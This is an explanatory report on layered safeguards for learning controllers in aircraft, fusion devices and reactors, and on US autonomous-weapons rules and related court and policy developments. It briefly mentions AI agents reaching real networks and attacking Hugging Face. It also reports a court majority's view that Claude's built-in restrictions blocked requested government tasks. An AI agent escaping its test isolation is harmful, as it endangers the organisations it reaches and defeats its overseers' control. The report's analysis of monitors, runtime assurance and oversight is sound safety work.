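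| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Machine learning combined with written rules | Active emergency braking, a second person in the car, and routine checks on the operator's attention | Volvo's braking left on, two people in each car, and live attention monitoring |
| AI agents, 2026 | Learning systems | Effective isolation from real networks, and prompt detection of any contact with them | Pauses in training and testing, and a promise of further safeguards at OpenAI |

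## Which technical safeguards stand between a learning program and the equipment?

The precautions missing from those four cases belong to a standard set that engineers can place between a learning program and a valve. The set consists of a network boundary, a rule on whether the plant carries out the program's commands at all, a limit on the size of those commands, a monitor that can override them, a separate protection system and a manual stop. Each layer stops only some dangerous commands, so engineers combine several.

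### Isolation and one-way links

Isolation keeps an experimental program's commands away from real equipment. Developers run the program on a network with no connection to the plant or the internet, so a command to close a coolant valve reaches only a simulated valve.

The program may still need live readings from the plant, and a one-way data link can supply them. A light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre sends the readings as pulses of light. The program's end has only a detector, so it cannot send anything back. A firewall is weaker because it blocks forbidden messages with software, and a wrong setting can let them through.

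Isolation fails when someone creates a way around it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control network had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB drive. Anthropic's models reached real organisations in 2026 because staff had misconfigured the tests. A one-way link also can't stop an operator from reading bad advice on a screen and carrying it out by hand.

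### Authority in stages

An isolated program never moves a real valve, so developers can't learn how it would behave in service. They usually expand its authority in stages, and only when the results so far are good.

| Stage for a coolant program | What happens to its commands | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | They move a simulated valve | Anything the simulator leaves out |
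| Hardware test | They move a real valve on a rig without nuclear fuel | Behaviour that only a real core produces |
| Recorded outputs | The plant stores them and carries out none | Errors that build up when the program is in control |
| Advice | An operator sees them and decides | Errors that the operator also misses |
| Limited control | They move the plant's valve over a narrow range | Rare conditions, and commands outside the range |
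| Wider control | They move the valve over the full approved range | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

Recording outputs is cheap and safe, but it hides errors that build up over time. Suppose the program lowers the flow by 0.1 percentage points too much every minute. During recording, the operator's setting replaces the program's each time, so the two never differ by more than 0.1 points. If the program were in control, the flow would be 10 points too low after 100 minutes unless the program corrected itself.

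Developers can use the simulation stage to find out where a program works. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to build up the plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and tested it on 1,024 simulated scenarios. In 58 per cent of them, the controller formed the intended type of plasma and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run. This fell to 28 per cent in scenarios with the highest target currents. Success depended mostly on the target current and the plasma's minor radius, which is half the thickness of the plasma ring. At 300 kiloamperes, for example, the controller was likely to form the intended plasma only if this radius was above about 23.5 cm. Engineers could use such a boundary to reject unsuitable targets in later stages. The researchers suspect that, without extra heating, no controller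 could reach the targets where failures were concentrated.

Staged authority fails when developers change the program without repeating the earlier stages, or when they advance it to meet a deadline. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that a military model should never get past the advice stage, so that its output can never directly trigger the use of force. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they didn't test it. Their proposal also leaves automation bias unsolved.

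### Limits on commands

A limiter is a short piece of ordinary code, or a circuit, between the program and the actuator. For the coolant program, it might keep the flow between 80 and 100 per cent of normal and let it change by at most 2 percentage points per second. If the program commands 40 per cent, the flow falls slowly and stops at 80. The engineers can check the limiter without understanding the program.

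Some limits come from the equipment itself. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that controls magnetic coils on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network's outputs run from −10 to +10, and the power electronics convert them into voltages that cannot exceed what the power supply can deliver.

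Equipment can exceed a limit even when the commands sent to it stay within that limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a limiter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for testing. It restricted commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is the force of normal gravity. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick to request far more, the commands stayed within the limits, but the force on the aircraft exceeded them by fractions of a g. This happened because the actuators responded in a more complicated way than the engineers had modelled. A wider margin would have prevented it.

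Fixed limits also do not change with the circumstances. A flow of 80 per cent may be enough in normal operation but too little when a coolant channel is partly blocked, and the limiter allows it in both cases.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance checks each command against the current state of the equipment. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. He observed that complex software often performs better than simple software but is harder to verify. A system can use the complex software safely if the simple software can always take over in time. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a simpler backup based on the older 747.

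A Simplex system has an unproven controller, a backup controller, and a monitor with a switch that selects which controller runs the equipment. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, the unproven controller may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. Engineers have to verify the backup, the monitor and the switch, but not the neural network.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the unproven controller's command would lead to:

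- if the predicted state is in the safe set, the equipment receives the unproven controller's command
- otherwise, it receives the backup's command.

The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can still keep the equipment within its limits, so it has to be smaller than the set of all states within those limits.

Suppose a learning program controls an electric heater in a test rig, where the heater stands in for a reactor core. The metal normally runs at 320 °C and must not exceed 350 °C. The backup cuts the power, but heat already in the heater can keep warming the metal by up to 3 °C per second for another five seconds. The monitor takes one reading per second, so the temperature can also rise by 3 °C before the next reading. The highest safe switching temperature is therefore

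350 − 3 × (1 + 5) = 332 °C.

If the monitor doesn't switch until 340 °C, the metal is still within its limit at that point, but it may reach 355 °C even if the switch is immediate.

A slower backup narrows the temperature range in which the learning program can operate. If the heater kept warming the metal for 12 seconds after the power was off, the monitor would have to switch at 311 °C, which is below the normal temperature, so the program would never be in control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) identifies this as the main restriction on Simplex, because the unproven controller can operate only where engineers have certified the backup. The paper proposes several backups, so that the system can choose the best one for the situation. In the paper's tests, this kept the system safe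 when faults were introduced and when a controller trained to imitate examples was in charge.

Fighter aircraft already apply the Simplex principle to people, with the pilot as the unproven controller and an automatic system as the supervisor. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. Singletary and colleagues describe a system that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

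A verified backup isn't always available. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. The paper proves that its version is safe, and in one case study neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands. Such a proof still assumes that the monitor correctly predicts where each command leads.

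The obvious backup for a weapon is to hold fire, which protects bystanders but not the people an air-defence battery is there to defend. The monitor is harder to design than the backup. Runtime assurance can limit where and when a learning program fires more easily than whom it fires at, because simple code can check a weapon's position, the time and the number of shots. A monitor that checked whether the person in the camera image is a soldier or a farmer would have to solve the same recognition problem as the program it supervises.

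### The barrier-function filter

A Simplex switch takes control away from the learning program completely. A barrier-function filter changes the program's command only as much as safety requires.

Let *h* be the safety margin, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the limit. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the learned one, and a command is permitted only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

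where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At the limit, *h* is zero and the margin may not shrink at all.

In the heater example, the margin is *h* = 350 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature in °C. When the temperature rises by 1 °C, the margin falls by 1 °C, so the rule becomes

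d*T*/d*t* ≤ *α*(350 − *T*).

Suppose the metal is at 340 °C and *α* is 0.1 per second. The permitted rise is 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C per second. If the program's command would raise the temperature by 3 °C per second, the filter cuts the rise to 1 °C per second. A command for 0.5 °C per second passes unchanged.

The permitted rise shrinks as the metal gets hotter, from 0.5 °C per second at 345 °C to 0.1 °C per second at 349 °C. If the program keeps sending commands for 3 °C per second, the temperature after *t* seconds is 350 − 10e^(−0.1*t*), which is 346.3 °C after 10 seconds and 349.5 °C after 30. It approaches 350 °C but never reaches it. With a larger *α*, the filter intervenes later. If *α* were 1 per second, a command for 3 °C per second would pass unchanged up to 347 °C.

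This guarantee assumes that the filter's corrections take effect immediately. If they reach the heater five seconds late while the temperature keeps rising at 3 °C per second, the temperature passes the limit after 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 seconds and is at 355 °C when the first correction arrives. Engineers can allow for the delay by lowering the filter's limit to 335 °C, a reduction of 15 °C, which is the most the temperature could rise in five seconds.

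The filter also fails if the sensor is faulty. If the sensor reads 4 °C too low, the filter holds the reading below 350 °C while the metal approaches 354 °C. The actuators may also be too weak. If the metal is at 340 °C and would warm by 2 °C per second even with the power off, no available command satisfies the rule.

Singletary and colleagues deal with weak actuators by combining a filter with a backup manoeuvre, which for their aircraft was a level turn through 180 degrees. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state. The margin *h* depends on how close the simulated turn would come to breaking a limit. Guardrails doesn't use the d*h*/d*t* rule. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

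command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

Here *β* is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, while at a limit *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. If *λ* is 0.5, a pilot command for 3 g and a backup command for 1 g combine to give 2 g.

Guardrails was tested on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor and ceiling and across a boundary on the map. Guardrails held these limits every time, but the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor, and Guardrails began to intervene earlier than it needed to. Its guarantee applies only to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

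Jäger and colleagues report a related weakness of safety filters called chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth. Chattering could wear out a valve even while the temperature stays within its limits.

Filters of this kind can also supervise learning programs. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter supervising a neural network that flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft. The network had learned by trial and error to hold a steady course, and the filter supplied the evasive manoeuvre. Between them, the two projects tested filters on a learned controller in simulation and a human pilot in the air, but not on a learned controller in a real aircraft.

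### A separate protection system

If a filter uses the same temperature sensor as the learning program, both can fail at once. An independent protection system has its own sensors, wiring, logic and power, and shares no software with the controller. It usually has one simple job, such as shutting down a reactor above a fixed temperature. Hardware interlocks do this kind of job for a radiation beam, but AECL left them out of the Therac-25.

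A common design has three sensors and triggers a shutdown when any two readings pass the limit, so one stuck sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause a false one. Many reactors use electromagnets to hold up their control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The protection system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core. The rods also fall without any command if the plant loses power.

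Separating the protection system from the learning program greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the coolant program sends a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours, and the protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command takes effect less than once in a million hours. To demonstrate that rate for the program alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need 3 million hours without a dangerous command, or 342 years with one copy running. Demonstrating the two rates separately, each with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,000 such hours, or four months, and 3,000 demands on the protection system without a failure. Confidence in the combined result is then at least 90 per cent.

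A shared part can cancel most of this benefit. Suppose the program and the protection system use the same temperature sensor, and once in 100,000 hours it sticks at a low reading while the core heats up. That raises the failure rate from one per million hours to eleven. Separate sensors can still fail together, for example if a flood reaches both or the same technician miscalibrates both. The protection system also covers only the hazards its designers thought of, so one that measures temperature won't react to a program that slowly wears out a pump.

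The calculation also depends on how often the program needs to be stopped. If distribution shift makes its dangerous commands ten times as frequent, accidents become ten times as frequent, even though the protection system is as reliable as before. Operators should therefore treat each automatic shutdown as evidence about the program and investigate it before reconnecting the program.

A manual stop button is the last layer. The button should break a circuit that has to stay closed for the equipment to run, so that a broken wire also stops it. If pressing the button completed a circuit instead, a broken wire could go unnoticed until an emergency. The button only helps if a supervisor notices the danger in time. On an aircraft, the equivalent is a switch that returns control to a pilot.

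### Learning programs that flew a fighter

Learning programs have also flown the X-62A. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme started with close-range dogfights between two aircraft and widened the programs' authority in stages. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), DARPA set up simulated trials first to reduce the risk. Teams trained programs to fly a detailed simulation of the F-16 and tested them against DARPA's own programs, one another's programs and expert human pilots. In August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights.

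Learning programs first flew the two-seat X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a new type of neural network for live autonomous flight within six months. Safety pilots sat on board the X-62A with a switch to disconnect the program. DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed the switch during the dogfights.

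The X-62A's own software also stood between an autonomous program and the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues explain that a Lockheed Martin module passes the aircraft's state to the program and converts the program's commands into lower-level ones. Other software then calculates how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so a program that commands a roll rate doesn't move these surfaces directly.

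DARPA counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Even if the software had never changed and no safety pilot had intervened, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the chance of an intervention was below about one in seven per flight. The case for letting the programs fly therefore rested much more on the people and software around them than on their record.

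The safety pilot could not guard against everything either. DARPA reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds, too little time for a pilot to notice a wrong turn and correct it. Separation rules and the other pilot had to provide most of the protection against a collision.

These flights provide evidence about flying but little about choosing targets. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. It also says the X-62A is too expensive and slow a way to test programs for the 1,000 or more uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force plans.

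### Learning programs that controlled a fusion device

No person stood ready to take over from the learning program on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, because no one could have reacted fast enough. Researchers often stretch the plasma vertically because it then holds its heat better, but a stretched plasma is unstable. If it drifts up or down, the drift grows exponentially until the plasma hits the wall. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) controlled a plasma whose drift had a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At 1,400 per second, an uncontrolled drift grows about 1,100-fold in five milliseconds (e^(1,400 × 0.005)).

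The program trained on up to 5,000 copies of a simulator at once, usually for one to three days. The finished network has 266,280 parameters. It reads magnetic sensors and coil currents, and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It has 50 microseconds for each calculation, and the researchers checked before each experiment that it would always finish in time.

Several features limited what the program could do:

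- A conventional controller created each plasma and held it steady, and the program took over at a preset moment.
- The network was frozen during the experiment.
- In training, the simulation stopped with a large penalty whenever the program broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current.
- The researchers also used penalties to keep the program away from conditions that the simulator represented badly.

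The penalties are weaker than the other two features, because they only teach a program to avoid a limit, whereas a limiter enforces it.

In the basic test, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma's current within 5 kA of its target and its edge within 2 cm. The typical errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm over 0.9 seconds. The program also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

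A learned program that does better in simulation can do worse on the real machine. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on TCV, compared two programs on the same task. In simulation, the second program's error in the plasma's shape was about half that of the first (0.18 cm against 0.35 cm), but on the real machine its error was larger (0.86 cm against 0.70 cm). One possible reason is that the real plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. In another experiment, the plasma began to oscillate vertically under a learned program and was lost 0.58 seconds after the program took over.

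Subbotin and colleagues gave the program control more gradually on DIII-D. It took over near the end of experiments, after other scientists had finished with them, so a failure would do little harm to their work. In the first test, a conventional controller for vertical position stayed on. In the next, the researchers extended the program's time in control from 0.5 to 3 seconds and switched the conventional controller off partway through. Switching it off did not affect the results, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall because the heating was stronger than in the training case.

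*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than ten experiments in which a learned program controlled the plasma's vertical position in a Chinese tokamak. In seven representative experiments, the program's typical error was 1 to 5 mm, about as good as the conventional controller's, and it used less coil effort. Adishchev and colleagues list five tokamaks on which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning (training by reward), counting simulations as well as real experiments.

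Fusion researchers can also use such a program as an adviser. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained one to plan how to shut a plasma down without losing control of it, then entered its plans by hand into the TCV tokamak's conventional control system. After some early failures, five consecutive high-performance plasmas ended at low current and energy. The researchers consider this approach easier to apply in future safety-critical tokamaks than real-time control by a learning program. People have time to check a plan before the experiment, which they could not do with 10,000 commands a second.

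### Why losing a plasma is milder than losing a reactor core

Fusion researchers can tolerate such failures because a fusion plasma goes out by itself. Fusion needs extremely high temperatures, and when the plasma touches the wall, it cools and the reaction stops. A small plasma also holds very little energy. In two of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the researchers lost control of a TCV plasma that still held about 4 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm a litre of water by 1 °C.

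Some machines routinely lose their plasma. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 experiments on EXL-50U, or 38 per cent, ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. A learning program that sometimes loses the plasma therefore adds little to a risk that engineers already have to design for.

Uranium fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive fission products keep decaying. The heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 570 tonnes of water a day. At Fukushima in 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and all three cores melted.

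A reactor's backup must stop the chain reaction and then keep cooling the core for days or longer without relying on the learning program. If the program has emptied a coolant tank or damaged a pump before the protection system shuts the reactor down, the shutdown alone may not prevent core damage.

The difference is smaller for large fusion machines. Wang and colleagues warn that the risk from disruptions becomes intolerable at high current and stored energy, because disruptions can damage the machine. They cite an experimental campaign at JET, a large tokamak in Britain, in which raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of experiments that ended in disruption from about 20 to about 50 per cent. A fusion power plant would also contain radioactive materials. But a lost plasma still stops producing fusion heat, so engineers start with a simpler problem than they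 do with a fission core.

### When a connection is defensible

The TCV program sent commands straight to the coils, and nobody could have approved or stopped them individually. This broke the rule that a person must stand between an unproven program and dangerous equipment, but the experiment was reasonable because losing the plasma would at worst have damaged the machine. On the X-62A, where a wrong command could have killed people, the programs ran on top of established flight software, with human pilots on board.

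Whether the rule against connecting an unproven program applies therefore depends on the safeguards that limit the program. Engineers can test these safeguards by assuming that the program sends the worst command it can at every moment, then asking whether the other layers would still keep everyone safe. The heater rig passes this test if its backup cuts the power at or below 332 °C and does not depend on the program's sensor. For a reactor, engineers must also show that cooling continues after shutdown, whatever the program did beforehand. A program that selects human targets fails the test if it can fire without approval, because no simple monitor can tell which people within range the program must not shoot.

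## What do military rules require before an autonomous weapon is used?

US policy requires tests, a legal review and usually the consent of three senior officials before an autonomous weapon is used. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A weapon that passes the reviews may select and attack targets, including people, without human approval. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

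The Department of Defense's current public policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers armed systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons, so it would not apply to a military version of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Three categories of weapon

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target.

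| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a particular target or group, and the weapon may track it and steer itself | A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects, and an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Needed, except for certain defences against objects |
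| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon selects, and nobody has to be able to step in | A drone that searches an area for tanks | Needed, except for non-lethal means such as jamming an object's electronics |

The directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, even with a human on the loop, because it can attack without further input.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chooses its targets, so two weapons with the same image-recognition program might be classified differently. A missile sent against six tanks on a particular road is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a target group. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous because the operator has selected only a type of target.

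Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend on the crew's procedures. A missile that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if those procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when its seeker switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into an area that nobody has checked, the missile in effect selects the target. People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating these definitions rather than replacing them.

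### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers must build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and no rule specifies when they must exercise this judgment. A ship's captain may do so by switching a defensive gun to automatic mode because an attack is likely. A commander may also do so by approving a mission hours before the weapon fires. For a bomb aimed at a building, the judgment would normally concern that building and the people in it.

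Other rules help ensure that the judgment is informed. Operators need controls that are easy to understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear steps for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must train them in what the weapon can and cannot do. These rules address information, competence and means, which are three of the conditions for effective supervision. They do less to ensure that operators have time to intervene. A supervised weapon must let its operator end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the rules do not require anyone to watch an unsupervised one.

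### Tests against an enemy who adapts

The weapon has to work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) called for measures that would "ensure" this. The 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work this way, a more achievable standard because no test can cover everything an enemy might do.

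Neither version of the directive sets a maximum failure rate. The Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the reviewers have to decide what is enough for each weapon. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trial attacks without a wrong target would support a claim that a drone chooses wrongly in fewer than one attack in 100, but someone would have to judge whether that rate is acceptable. Under the directive, reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

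After the first operational tests, testers must check again that critical safety features still work every time the weapon's software changes. If a change creates a new operating state, they must also examine how the weapon behaves in it, and larger changes may require testing the whole weapon again. These rules cover a retrained neural network. The directive does not forbid a program that keeps learning in service, but such a program would be very hard to fit into these rules.

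The directive also requires proof that developers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming can conflict with retesting. If an enemy paints its tanks in a new pattern and developers retrain the program overnight, commanders must either wait for the tests or use a program that nobody has tested properly.

### Ending an attack

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only the time, and the 2023 revision added the area.

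Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 5-by-5-kilometre area for 20 minutes. A timer and a map boundary can end the search even if the drone has lost its radio link, but they don't stop it from attacking a farmer's truck inside the area before the time runs out. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't require anyone to watch it continuously.

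The 2012 version had a separate rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting targets no operator had chosen if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical effect is probably small, because a weapon that selects new targets after losing communications is autonomous by definition and so needs senior review unless an exemption covers it.

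### The senior review and its exemptions

Weapons that need senior review must pass it twice. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

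At the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects other than the target, and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they examine demonstrated results and a completed legal review. They must also verify that the military will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. This monitoring is a sensible precaution against distribution shift if the military can collect such data during a war. Prototypes in operational use also need the second review, because the directive's definition of fielding includes them.

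An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Training it on new pictures of the same tank might not require a new review, but adding trucks to its target list probably would.

Most of the exemptions concern defence. An operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it attacks only "materiel" (equipment) and defends a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed uncrewed one. For bases and crewed platforms, the incoming attack must also be urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defence. A crewed aircraft counts as equipment, so a battery that automatically fired at one, such as the British Tornado that a Patriot crew fired at, could have been exempt. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment.

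No exemption covers a lethal autonomous weapon designed to attack people, but the senior officials may approve such a weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, this waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, but another section still requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon.

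### President Trump's order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a yearly review. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the update must account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities. The memorandum also calls for AI that respects the chain of command and that people can steer and control.

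In late September the press reported that the new directive was not public, and no copy appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have completed the directive without releasing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide, but outsiders can't be sure that all of it still applies.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter about the future. The chapter predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a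 need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present, so the reply is compatible with the new chapter. Doctrine doesn't approve any particular weapon. A weapon built to fit the new chapter would have to go through the directive's reviews, if the new version of the directive keeps them.

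The Pentagon is preparing for far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would authorise a similar command, with its own budget and its own authority for operational tests (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). In October only the Senate text contained this provision, so it may not become law. Neither plan would loosen the rules for approving a weapon, but a command whose job is to spread drones quickly would have reason to want quick test results, which makes outside review more important.

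### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to restrict how the military uses its program. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits an autonomous weapon once it has passed the reviews.

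After the negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

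According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

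The majority's concern has some merit, because people can die if a missile defence system does not fire when ordered. But the judges had to decide only whether the government could exclude a supplier, not whether Claude or any similar model could safely control a weapon.

NSPM-11 will make it harder for suppliers to keep such restrictions. Mondaq reports that the memorandum calls for contract terms that stop any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system the government relies on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. If suppliers can't set their own limits, the military will have to use its tests and reviews to catch what a supplier might have refused.

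### The existing law of war

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war already applies to them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists the law's main requirements: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

Suppose a drone finds a tank parked beside a bus. To distinguish between them, its program has to recognise both. To judge proportionality, someone has to weigh the likely deaths on the bus against the military value of destroying the tank now. A recognition program contains no estimate of that value. If children get off the bus after the launch, the duty to take precautions may require calling off the attack, but this is possible only if the drone or a person detects them.

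Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology can't understand the signals in such a situation the way a human can.

States also have to review new weapons before they use them. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its own policy requires similar reviews. Each country reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. For a learning system, the lawyers need test data that shows where it fails, because without it they can't say in which circumstances the weapon would be unlawful.

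### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. Countries did reach consensus on a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. But when talks on landmines stalled, supporters of a ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately, without several of the largest military powers.

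On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a future agreement. The Dutch foreign minister put the number of states at 128, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon, require human judgment and control, and include measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability, according to the group's chair, whose remarks are reported in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They also require that users be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined the weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, which is close to the Pentagon's definition.

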